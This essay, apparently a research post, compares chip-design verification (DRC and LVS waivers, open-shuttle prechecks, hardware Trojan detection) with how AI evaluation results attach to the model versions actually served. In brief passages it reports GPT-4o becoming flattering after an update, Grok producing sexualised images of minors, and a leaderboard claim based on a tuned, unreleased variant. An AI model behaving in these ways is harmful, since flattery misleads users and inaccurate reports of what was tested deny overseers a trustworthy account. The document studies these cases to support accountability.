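Koranne and Adke report that a sample of Mentor's customers had been handling an average of 5,500 waivers by hand in each round of checking, which took 2,280 hours. The new system cut this to 100 waivers and 300 hours, reductions of 98 and 87 percent. The remaining waivers took three hours each on average, up from about 25 minutes, presumably because the software had already dealt with the easy ones.

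The system made DRC run 1 to 6.1 percent longer on four chip designs, adding 2 to 13 minutes. (The running times for the design listed at 1 percent give an increase of 1.7 percent.) It also removed 84 to 100 percent of the waivers that engineers would otherwise have had to handle.

These figures come from the company selling the tool, and the paper doesn't give the number of customers. They measure only the work saved. Koranne and Adke conclude that design teams need not worry about missing real errors, but they report no test of this. One could test it by planting known errors close to waived ones and counting how many the software hid.

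### When the surroundings cause the failure

Density rules, such as SkyWater's moving-window rule, depend on what surrounds the core. If a layer has too little metal, polishing at the factory can leave shallow hollows in it. In *13.3 Design rules for Dummy Metal addition*, GlobalFoundries tells designers to measure metal density in a square 200 micrometres wide that moves 100 micrometres at a time. If the whole die has less than 30 percent metal, they should add dummy metal, which carries no signal.

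Suppose a stricter foundry required at least 30 percent metal in every square. A core 600 micrometres wide is 40 percent metal, except for a 200-micrometre-wide strip that is 28 percent metal and starts 50 micrometres from the core's left edge. When the designer checks the core alone, the first square begins at that edge. It covers 50 micrometres of the denser area and 150 of the strip, so its density is (50×40 + 150×28)/200, or 31 percent. The next square is also 31 percent and the others are higher, so the core passes.

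In the full chip, the squares start from the chip's edge instead. If this shifts them by 50 micrometres relative to the core, one square lies exactly over the strip and fails at 28 percent. Another square may straddle the core's right edge. If half of it covers the core at 40 percent metal and half covers a neighbour at 10 percent, it averages 25 percent and also fails. The same square would pass if the neighbour had 20 percent metal.

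Koranne and Adke say that integrators must waive density errors inside a core because they can't change the core. That is a weaker justification than the foundry's judgement that a violation does no harm. If a square straddles the core's edge, the integrator may also be able to add dummy metal outside the core. DRC merges overlapping squares that fail into one large error, part of which may lie outside the core. Koranne and Adke's software splits the error back into squares, waives those that qualify, and merges the rest again.

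Newer processes have added more rules of this kind. In Semiconductor Engineering's *IP Management And Development At 5/3nm*, Ferguson says that engineers could once be confident that a core which was clean by itself would stay clean in a larger design, but that this is now much harder. One reason is that foundries print some layers with two masks, because neighbouring shapes are too close together for one. Software assigns each shape to a mask, and an assignment that works for a core alone may have to change when other shapes are placed next to it. Another reason is that some spacing rules depend on voltage. If the integrator connects a core to a voltage its designer didn't expect, gaps that were wide enough can become violations.

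The fix can be as simple as leaving more space around the core. In the worst case, the supplier has to rebuild the core, which Synopsys says can take weeks or months.

### What to rerun after a change

The checks that an integrator has to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | Core's checksum | Checks to rerun | Existing waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the core | No longer matches | DRC and LVS on the core, then on the full chip | Lapse until the foundry approves them for the new version |
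| New rule deck | Still matches | DRC on the core and the full chip, and LVS if the extraction rules have changed | Need review against the new rules |
| New surrounding chip | Still matches | DRC and LVS on the full chip | Apply where the errors still match closely enough |

A new rule deck is the easiest change to miss, because the core's checksum stays the same. SkyWater's release notes for its 130-nanometre design kit show how much a deck can change while the process keeps its name. Version 1.3.0, from September 2019, updated two rules and added 25 to support new 20-volt devices. In an earlier update, in May 2018, SkyWater changed the deck to match the dimensions of certain devices so that one group of cells would pass. This may have been a proper correction, but those cells went from failing to passing because the rules changed.

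Siemens still sells Mentor's waiver system and advertises it with the slogan "Waived Once, Waived Forever". Ferguson is more careful in Electronic Design, and asks whether anyone has changed the core or the rule file since the foundry granted the waiver. Ferguson writes that tools can now store a snapshot of the core, its waivers and the associated rules, and warn users if any of them changes. AI evaluators would need similar snapshots and warnings. If the owners of a benchmark revise its questions or scoring, a checkpoint's hash will still match the one in the old report, but the old score will not show how the model does on the new test.

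A new design kit can also affect a core in ways that DRC doesn't measure. Tom Wong of the design-software company Cadence tells Semiconductor Engineering that foundries now release kits while they are still developing the process, and that the early timing models are "aspirational, at best". When the foundry corrects the models, engineers only need to recalculate the core's speed and power if it has enough margin. Otherwise, they have to lower its specification or redesign it, even though its layout has not changed and may still pass DRC.

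### How suppliers requalify a revised core

Foundries seem to publish little about how they requalify revised cores. Semiconductor Engineering's *Importance Of Qualifying IP Revisions* describes a procedure for suppliers. A core comes as a set of files, including its layout, netlist and timing data, and software compares the old and new versions of each one. Engineers waive the differences they expected and fix the others. The comparison catches side effects, such as a layout edit that also slows the circuit. According to the article, the industry has no standard tool for the job.

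The integrator also has to track the version of everything in use. Ferguson warns that each version of a core needs the matching version of its waivers. Dean Drako, head of the design-management company IC Manage, recommends a bill of materials that lists every block in a chip with its version number. He says some teams leave bought cores out of their records because they don't plan to change them, then run into trouble when they need a different version. SkyWater's version numbers also include the testing status of a kit or library. According to its *Versioning Information*, a first digit of 0 means the kit or library has not been fully qualified, 1 means it has passed qualification tests but not been verified in hardware, and 2 means it has passed both. The full number ends with a short hash that identifies the exact files.

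The car industry has more detailed rules for finished chips. *Customer Notifications of Product and/or Process Changes (PCN) of Electronic Components* (2024) is a guideline from the German industry association ZVEI, whose working group included the foundries GlobalFoundries and X-FAB. It requires a chip supplier to notify customers before any change to a chip's active elements or wiring, even if the supplier expects no effect. A separate table lists the tests to consider for each kind of change. The supplier does some of these tests, and customers may need to do others on their own circuit boards or in the finished application.

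The guideline treats firmware, the software built into a chip, more leniently. If the supplier expects a firmware change not to affect the customer, a note for information is enough. Anyone adapting these rules for AI would have to decide whether new weights are more like a redesigned circuit or a firmware update.

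## An open chip program in 2021 and what its checks missed

Companies usually keep their layouts and check reports private, so outsiders rarely learn whether a core with a clean report worked once it was made. One exception is a series of shuttles run by SkyWater and Efabless, a company that helped newcomers get chips made. A shuttle is a manufacturing run in which many designs share wafers and split the cost. *Wildcat* (2025), a paper on processors for teaching, reports that Google paid for the chips, their packaging and a circuit board if the design was open source. That sponsorship has ended, according to the paper. The check logs of many projects are also public.

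SkyWater announced 40 designs for the first shuttle, and Efabless counted 56 projects for the second. More than half the projects came from people who had never designed a chip, so the program relied heavily on its automatic checks.

### The carrier chip and the user's block

Every design went inside a standard carrier chip called Caravel, which Efabless' *Caravel Harness* describes. Caravel contains a small processor, some memory, and a space of 2.92 by 3.52 millimetres for the user's block. The block connects to the outside through 38 input and output pads. Firmware on the carrier's processor configures these pads, so a fault in the carrier can cut off a working block.

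The user's layout has to sit in a standard wrapper with a fixed name and fixed pin positions. Efabless then puts the wrapper into the carrier. Like a company that hosts other people's AI models, Efabless supplies the surroundings and has to make sure that customers have not changed them.

### Two logs from the second shuttle

Before accepting a project, Efabless ran a script called the precheck. Efabless' *MPW Precheck* describes the steps as they stood for the third shuttle. The script first checks licences and paperwork. It then hashes the carrier files in the user's project and compares the hashes with a published list, to confirm that the user worked with the latest Caravel. Next, it XORs the user's wrapper with the blank original, but only outside the user's rectangle, where nothing should have changed. Two programs, Magic and KLayout, then run DRC on the layout. The last checks cover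 the manufacturing grid and metal density.

The foss-eda-tools repository contains logs for two analogue projects on the second shuttle, which had slots 40 and 6.

| Check | Slot 40 | Slot 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of carrier files | Passed | Failed for 20 files |
| XOR outside the user's area | 41 differences | No differences |
| DRC with Magic | 12,108 violations | Passed |
| DRC with KLayout | 2,759 violations | Passed |
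| Manufacturing grid | Failed: KLayout produced no results file | Passed |
| Metal density | Passed | Failed |

The hash check and the XOR comparison gave opposite results for both projects because they examine different files. The 20 files that failed for slot 6 were all carrier files, 18 of circuit code and two scripts. The user could have had old copies of these and still left the wrapper's border untouched. In slot 40, the carrier files were up to date, but the user's layout had shapes where it should have matched the blank wrapper. An AI provider could make either mistake. For instance, it could serve the approved checkpoint with an outdated misuse filter, which a hash of the checkpoint would not reveal.

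The hash failure in slot 6 was probably easy to fix, since the remedy in both the log and the foss-eda-tools troubleshooting notes is to move to the latest version of Caravel. The 41 differences in slot 40 needed someone to look at each one, because the count does not show whether a shape is a harmless leftover or a wire running into the carrier.

Slot 40's DRC total is less serious than it looks. About two thirds of Magic's violations, 7,946 of them, broke a single rule, which requires 0.3 micrometres between certain regions of diffusion. One badly drawn cell that the designer copied many times could produce that many. Magic also counts some errors more than once. Its report for another project on the same shuttle, also in foss-eda-tools, includes a note that the count should be divided by 3 or 4. Dividing slot 40's total the same way would give about 3,000 to 4,000 violations, much closer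 to KLayout's figure, although the two programs check different sets of rules.

The grid check in slot 40 failed because KLayout did not write a results file, so nobody learned whether the layout was on the grid. It was correct for the script to count this as a failure, because a script that only checked for reported errors would have found none and passed the layout.

A log also describes a project at only one moment. The designers of slot 6 later committed their final layout and results, and foss-eda-tools' *final gds & signoff results* shows a new log replacing the one with the 20 failures. The factory may therefore not have received the layout that failed the density check.

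### Who ran LVS

Neither log includes an LVS step. The third shuttle's precheck did compare the user's netlist with the layout, but only by the number and names of component instances. It would therefore miss a gate input connected to the wrong net, an error that LVS catches.

Efabless' precheck repeated the designers' DRC but left LVS to them. The submission checklist had a box, which designers ticked themselves, stating that the finished blocks were LVS and DRC clean. On Efabless' project page *soc dv*, the designers ticked this box but left the box for full-chip simulation empty.

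By August 2023 the precheck had grown to 14 checks but still did not include LVS, according to a log in UNIC-CASS's tutorial *Running precheck and getting the design ready for tapeout*. The log does give the versions of KLayout, Magic and the process design kit. A later version of the precheck, described in *Backend Checks*, runs LVS down to the individual devices, as does ChipFoundry's *cf-precheck*, a current tool for the same kind of shuttle. Whether a block that "passed precheck" has been through LVS therefore depends on which version was used.

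### The first chips come back

When wafers from the first shuttle arrived in 2021, Efabless found within about a week that the carrier could not control its input and output pads properly. That October, the company reported in *Update for OpenLANE Timing Issues and MPW-2 / 3* (Jeff, 2021) that timing was the cause.

Most digital circuits work in step with a clock signal. A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit. At each tick it copies the value at its input, which appears at its output a moment later. Designers often connect flip-flops in a row, called a shift register, so that every bit moves along one place per tick. But the clock signal travels along wires, and it may reach the second flip-flop later than the first. By then the first may already have put out its new bit, and the second copies that instead of the old one. The old bit is lost, and the new one ends up one place too far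 along. Engineers call this a hold violation, because the old value did not hold long enough at the second flip-flop's input.

Suppose the first flip-flop's new value reaches the second 0.35 nanoseconds after the first receives the tick. The second receives the tick 0.4 nanoseconds after the first, and its input must stay steady for another 0.05. The old value therefore has to stay at the second's input for 0.45 nanoseconds, but the new value replaces it after 0.35. The margin, which engineers call slack, is 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.1 nanoseconds, and negative slack means a violation. If the designer adds a buffer that delays the data by 0.15 nanoseconds, the slack becomes +0.05 and the circuit works.

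This calculation does not include the time between ticks. Tiny Tapeout's *Split Flops* points out that slowing the clock therefore cannot fix a hold violation once the chip is made. A slower clock does help with the opposite fault, a setup violation, in which the data arrives too late. OpenLane's *Achieving Timing Closure* advises designers to prioritize hold violations because they can leave a chip "completely non-functional".

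A layout with this fault can pass both DRC and LVS. Every wire can have a legal width and spacing, and the first flip-flop's output connects to the second one's input, as the schematic requires. The delays depend partly on wire length, and LVS compares connections without calculating delays. An AI service can similarly give wrong answers even though its weights have not changed.

Engineers check for hold violations with a separate program, a static timing analyser, which adds up the delays along each path. OpenLane, the free software that most of the digital designers used to turn code into layouts, assumes early on that the clock reaches every flip-flop at once, so an analysis at that stage can't find any hold violations. A later analysis has to use the resistance and capacitance of the actual wires. According to Efabless' *Checking MPW Submissions for Timing Violations* (2021), the first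 shuttle's problem involved extracting these values from the layout and then detecting violations.

Designers had no warning of this. Jeff's second post, *Instructions for verifying timing on MPW projects* (2021), explained that older versions of OpenLane reported designs as successfully completed even when they still had timing faults. Efabless changed the software so that it builds a better clock network and stops if it can't correct the timing errors it finds. Jeff also consoled participants by noting that more than 40 of them had delivered designs that were "DRC clean and manufacturable". This was true, but a clean DRC report is meant to show only that a design can be manufactured.

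### The second shuttle

Efabless stopped the second shuttle before fabrication to repair the carrier's clock, but it did not reopen the users' blocks for changes. Anyone who had used an older OpenLane could rerun the timing analysis and learn that a block was faulty, but could submit a corrected version only to a later shuttle. Matt Venn, who teaches a course on chip design, submitted corrected versions of a group of students' designs to a later shuttle. He explains in *Zero to ASIC* that the designers presumed the second-shuttle versions had hold violations because they had made them with the same tools as the first.

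The repair did not fully work. In September 2022, *Monday MPW-2 Update* (Jeff, 2022) reported tests on 18 of the second shuttle's chips, which SkyWater had made. Engineers could configure all the pads on only four chips, and 70 to 85 percent of the pads on many of the others. The faults were in the shift register that carries the settings to the pads, and another *Monday MPW-2 Update* explains that their pattern had to be measured separately for each chip. The best operating voltage also varied from chip to chip. Small manufacturing differences are enough to determine whether a path with almost no slack meets its timing requirement.

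Efabless also ran a commercial timing analyser from Synopsys on the design. According to the *Monday MPW-2 Update* of 19 September, the analyser found one of the hold violations seen in the laboratory tests but missed the others. So checking the right property with a well-established tool still did not fully predict how the chips behaved. The mismatch could have come from the wire data, the analyser's settings or the cell library, and Efabless was still investigating.

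Engineers rescued some of these chips by measuring each chip's faults and sending it settings that allowed for them. This got two of three outputs working on one of Venn's blocks. *Taping Out Open Source Silicon in Practice*, a talk for Efabless (Wright, 2023), describes problems on the first five shuttles and dates the first success to May and June 2023. The company's remedies included checklists, automation, more staff, design reviews, and control over how fast the carrier and tools changed.

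### Tying the build to a commit

From the third shuttle on, a rule addressed a different risk, that someone might edit a design after it had passed. The projects were kept in Git, which stores successive versions of a set of files. Each saved version, called a commit, has an identifier that Git computes by hashing its contents. Users first had to pass the precheck and then run a second job, called tapeout, which combined the block with Caravel. Tapeout took the commit identifier from the precheck run that the user selected and built that version. Users could keep editing until the deadline, but if they did, they had to run both jobs again.

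Previously, a project could contain a log and a layout with nothing to show that the log was for that layout. Under the new rule, the build starts from the checked version, so nobody has to remember to compare them. AI developers could do the same with a deployment job that accepts only an identifier produced by a completed evaluation. This would prevent an engineer from evaluating one checkpoint and deploying another by mistake, though a provider could still send users to a server that the job did not set up.

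The commit identifies what went into the build. The tapeout job then changes the layout by placing the block in the carrier and adding filler metal, so it measures the metal density again at the end. The other precheck results apply to the block as it was before these changes.

The identifier also does not fix the version of the checks. Members of the Zero to ASIC course sent a collection of designs through the fourth shuttle and then resubmitted it to the fifth. The fifth shuttle's precheck found problems in one of the designs, a small computer called hacksoc, and the members removed it.

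### Comparing a chip with its layout

These checks all examine files, so none could detect a factory that used the wrong masks or an attacker who changed the layout after its designers handed it over. Detecting either requires taking a finished chip apart and comparing it with the design.

*Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts*, by Harris, Larson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a way to make that comparison. The method starts from a layout that software has reconstructed from microscope images. An XOR comparison with the original layout would report differences almost everywhere, because imaging makes wires look thicker or thinner, shifts whole layers, and adds specks of dirt. Most of these differences do not affect which wires connect to which, so the method compares connections instead.

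Ordinary LVS is badly suited to this as well. LVS software uses transistors to tell one net from another, and the images may show only the wiring. Harris and colleagues therefore add artificial resistors wherever a wire crosses the edge of the small patch under examination, so that LVS can use those instead. Their other main method, written for KLayout, follows each wire from where it enters the patch to every point where it leaves, and lists any missing or extra exits.

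They tried both methods on layouts to which they had added known differences. Both passed seven simple tests. Of five harder ones, the LVS method passed three and the KLayout method four. The LVS method missed a case in which one wire was broken and two others were wrongly joined, and the KLayout method failed on a wire that forked at the edge of the patch. A third method, based on the electrical properties of the wires, was far too sensitive. It reported 22,725 discrepancies for a single harmless hole in a wire, and none after the group simplified the results. The tests used edited files and small patches, so the scores do not measure how often the methods would find a fault in a real chip.

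*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study that Puschner, Moos and colleagues presented in 2023, used real chips to test whether the researchers could detect a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip. Moos had designed four chips, each for a different generation of manufacturing process, and had them made. The researchers could not alter the finished chips, so Moos made ten changes to each design file instead. The others then had to find where chip and file disagreed, without knowing where to look. In each file, Moos replaced four logic cells with filler cells, which occupy empty space and have no logical function. The real chip then had four more logic cells than the file showed, as if an attacker had added them. In the other six changes, Moos exchanged a logic cell for a different one.

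The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned the photographs with the design file, cut out the picture of each cell, and compared it with a reference picture of the cell that should be there according to the file.

| Process | Cells | "Added" logic cells found | Exchanged logic cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
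|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features. There were also 517 false alarms, so only about one flagged cell in fifteen was a real change. A person would have to check every flagged cell, which is manageable for four chips. Dirt caused 161 of the false alarms. Puschner says in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

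The team hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and better software would find the rest. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, tested part of this idea by reanalysing the same images. They compared the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots. Their method found all the changes Moos had made and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

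But Dorschel and colleagues also looked for changes that an informed attacker would choose, and found some that the images could not reveal. The 28-nanometre process has five pairs of cells with different functions but identical patterns of dots. Most of the pairs that are hardest to tell apart are opposites, such as a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, they laid out an open-source processor that passed DRC and LVS, then swapped two such cells. The altered processor would give every program the highest level of privilege, including access to stored passwords and keys. They did not manufacture it, but they had photographs of nearly all the cells it used, and the swap would not have been visible in images of the chip.

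Comparing hashes at the factory would catch this if the attacker changed the layout file, but not if they changed the masks. Dorschel and colleagues note that other kinds of microscopy might distinguish the cells, though they are expensive, and that electrical tests might detect the difference. As a cheaper measure, they suggest that designers of sensitive chips identify the lookalike cells in a library beforehand and avoid using them.

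This kind of inspection destroys the chip, so people have to examine a few chips from the same batch and assume that the ones they use match. This is usually reasonable for the pattern of cells and wires, because one set of masks prints the whole batch. It is less safe for timing. The 18 chips from the second shuttle, for example, shared a layout but differed in which pads worked.

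## Published AI evaluations and the models served under the same name

Starting with its third shuttle, Efabless built each chip from a commit that had passed the precheck, so the checked and submitted designs shared an identifier. AI developers may follow similar rules internally, but customers see only a report of evaluation results, a model name, and the answers they receive. They can tell whether the results apply to those answers only if the report identifies the tested model exactly and something besides the provider's word shows that the server is running it.

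### Bound and unbound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis formalize their condition for applying an evaluation result to later use. They write r(i; c) for the configuration that a name i resolves to on an occasion c. The name is stable over a set of occasions C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A claim about the model is bound over C if the name is stable over C and resolves to a configuration rather than to nothing, and unbound otherwise.

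The condition about reaching nothing covers retired models. A name that always returns an error is stable, but nobody can use it to check an old result. For example, Abraham and Bucknall note that on 20 April 2026 Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Amazon's hosting service, AWS Bedrock, listed the model until 10 September. For those 143 days, a researcher could try to repeat an old test through Amazon but not through Anthropic.

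An unbound claim may still be true and come from careful testing, but later readers can't tell which system it describes. A claim can be bound over a short period and unbound over a longer one. DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases behind that name in nineteen months. A score for "deepseek-chat" is unbound over the whole period, but it could be bound between two releases, which were about two months apart on average, if DeepSeek changed nothing else that mattered.

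DeepSeek also began serving DeepSeek-V2.5 under two existing names, deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder. It kept both names so that customers' software would go on working, but a customer who compared them after the change would have been testing the same model twice.

DeepSeek described these changes in its release notes. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "silent update" only for a change that materially affects behaviour without public disclosure, so an announced change of alias is not a silent update. Customers can use the notes to work out which model answered on a given date, but they cannot tell from the name alone.

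### Two incidents in April 2025

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and withdrew the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. Researchers who had tested it days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied, and anyone who tested it during those four days had results for a version that was soon withdrawn.

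A published hash of the weights would have revealed the update immediately, but not that the new model flattered people. Requiring a new evaluation for new weights would have helped only if that evaluation tested for flattery. Similarly, a changed checksum on a chip core triggers a new DRC run, but DRC doesn't detect timing faults.

Ristea and Mavroudis give a second example, in which the uncertainty affected regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. It remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. A regulator needs to be able to identify both versions to confirm the fix.

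In the other incident of April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised the model's high score on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The model that ranked second there was an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta's announcement used that phrase, but LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized. When LMArena added the released version, it ranked 32nd.

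Anyone could identify the released Maverick by downloading and hashing it, but outsiders had no copy of the model the voters had seen to compare it with. GPT-4o users, by contrast, could find out what earlier evaluators had reported but not which version they were now using.

Companies often let the public try a model before its official release. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) lists 20 cases from 2025 and 2026 in which nine companies released models anonymously under codenames. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. It accepted up to 1,048,576 tokens (words or parts of words). Six days later, the Chinese developer Zhipu revealed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash, which has an official limit of 1,310,720 tokens. An earlier preview, Polaris Alpha, accepted 262,144 tokens, while GPT-5.1, the model behind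 it, accepted about 400,000.

Different limits show that the preview and the released service had different configurations, but not necessarily different weights, because a provider can set such limits in its serving software. Someone needs to establish what else changed before applying a preview's score to the released model.

### What the Silent Updates Scorecard found

Abraham and Bucknall checked how much providers disclose about such differences. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about each of nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also includes four questions about each of seven hosts, which run models that may come from other companies. One person answered the questions using public documents and ordinary use of the APIs, and recorded the evidence for each score.

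| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of successive versions | 6 |
| Documents names that stay fixed to one snapshot | 5 |
| Allows outsiders to benchmark its models | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently reaches | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
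| Lets an outsider confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular model versions | 0 |

Most of these companies evaluate their models and publish the results, but it is difficult to match a result to a model that customers can request. OpenAI's forty-page system card for GPT-5 gives safety scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while API customers could request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing in the card that showed which dated snapshot produced the scores. A DRC report that names the SkyWater rule deck but not its version leaves the same kind of doubt.

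Only Anthropic names the evaluated snapshot. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names have had no dates, but each is meant to refer to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic states in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall call this only a partial success, because some of the card's dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions with safeguards removed.

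Suppose the final snapshot solves 40 percent of the tasks on such a test, an earlier one 45 percent, and a version without safeguards 52 percent. The card would list 52 percent. If the danger threshold is 60 percent, reporting the highest score is a sound way to show that the released model falls below it, since every tested version does. But an outsider who repeated the test on the served model would measure about 40 percent, and might wrongly suspect that Anthropic had replaced the model.

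Even when an evaluation names the snapshot it tested, customers have to take the provider's word that the API serves the same one. The API returns a model name with each answer, but the provider writes that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider with a public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name match those in the evaluation.

Chatbot users get even less information. Seven of the nine companies run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral lists chatbot updates in its developer changelog. A regulator who sees a chatbot misbehave therefore can't assume that businesses using the API have the same version.

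Hosts add further differences. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a four-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves it without disclosing the format. An evaluation run through one of these companies may not describe what another's customers receive under the same model name.

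Outsiders could repeat the evaluations themselves, but the terms of service may forbid it. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking, although the company earned the highest percentage of the points available to it on the Scorecard. Five other companies forbid customers to use their services to build competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions because a company could apply them to benchmarking. That reading is debatable for academic research, but it has some support. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

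One author scored the companies, and the other checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies separately, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. The paper also gives two different counts, three and four, for the companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing versions. These problems make the total scores, which range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37, less reliable than they look.

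The zeros in the table are better supported, because a single counterexample would overturn each one and Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and the appendices of system cards for counterexamples. But a zero means only that the public can't see a link, since a provider may keep exact internal records of which checkpoint it tested and deployed. Abraham and Bucknall also propose rules for when a change should trigger disclosure or a new evaluation.

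### Which checkpoint a system card describes

Newer system cards can combine results from several versions of a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports results from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, and gives outside testers different iterations of the model, some trained to avoid harm and some not.

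In one test, Anthropic measured how well the helpful-only version could run online influence campaigns. The score fell within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. Testing this version is a sensible way to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but the result does not measure how often the public model would help with such a campaign.

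Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is the public product, with safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos is for vetted users. A hash of the weights would be the same for both, although one may refuse a request that the other answers. Anthropic says each section of the card states which of the two it tested, which readers need to know as much as which checkpoint was tested.

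Even the label "Mythos 5.1" can be ambiguous. Anthropic describes it in one part of the card as having no safeguards, and in another part as having more permissive safeguards than Fable. If vetted customers receive a version with safeguards, results from a version without them may overstate what those customers can get the model to do.

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described another pair built on one underlying model, with an optional fast mode that generates text up to 2.5 times as quickly for a higher price. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews most major system cards, found no meaningful differences between the introductory section of the new card and those of earlier cards. He did not discuss checkpoints there, but his comment suggests that Anthropic still tests the final snapshot by default.

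Two different sets of weights can also answer queries sent to one model name. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it explained that a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer some of the queries sent to Fable 5. Anthropic found that Fable 5 handed over to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks and scored about the same as Opus 4.8. An outsider who ran only those tasks might conclude that Anthropic was secretly serving an older model, although the handover was part of the announced design. A list of authorized configurations for Fable 5 would therefore have to include Opus 4.8 and the conditions for using it.

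Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later. In three sections, figures labelled "Mythos" should have been labelled "Fable". Readers of the first version would have attributed those results to the wrong product, even if Anthropic had run every test correctly.

The same revision dealt with a set of safeguards concerning the development of advanced language models. The first version of the card described these safeguards as they were initially, and Anthropic notes in the revised card that some concerns about the model's welfare relate to that earlier form. A change to the safeguards made part of the card out of date within two days. A hash of the weights would not have detected that change.

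Outside evaluators may see a model earlier still. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, contributed a summary to the system card for Mythos 5.2. It made the observations in that summary by 23 September, 47 days before the model's release, and elsewhere calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early" (METR, 2026). The name suggests that Anthropic had a later snapshot. If Anthropic released that one, METR's conclusions about "Claude Mythos 5.2" rest on tests of a snapshot that customers don't use. Early testing is useful because it gives the developer time to act on the findings, but someone would then need to show that later training did not change the results.

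An early checkpoint can also distort a comparison between two models. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that it generally did better than an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Further training before release may have given Preview some of the same improvement, so a customer moving from the released Preview to Mythos 5 might see a smaller gain.

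Evaluation reports have versions, as rule decks do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, and its change log lists revisions from 9 September. One revision clarifies which of the alignment tests OpenAI constructed after training the model. This affects how to read the scores, because a developer can train a model on a test that already exists. Citations of the card should give its date as well as the model's name.

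Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) uses the family name and allows for new evaluations "as the model is improved or revised", so the card and the model can both change under one name. A reader who returns to such a card may find better scores without the older ones to compare them with.

In 2025, Google DeepMind added a footnote to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro to distinguish two versions. The model that the card had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" became "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and the newer one became "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)". A researcher who had copied scores for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" from the old card would then appear to be describing the newer model.

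### OpenAI's system fingerprint

OpenAI has offered customers a more detailed identifier than a model name. Its API could return a short string called system_fingerprint with each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. OpenAI advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system had changed. If the values had stayed constant for each model snapshot, evaluators could have quoted them in their reports.

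Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values between 11 March and 10 May 2026, taking 11,600 for each of six model names in batches of 100. Every request used the same prompt, the same account in the United States, a temperature of zero and the same seed, the number that starts the random choice of words. Any change in the value therefore had to come from OpenAI's side.

| Model name | Type of name | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
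|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Snapshot | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshot | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Snapshot | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Snapshot | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 7.2% | 223 |

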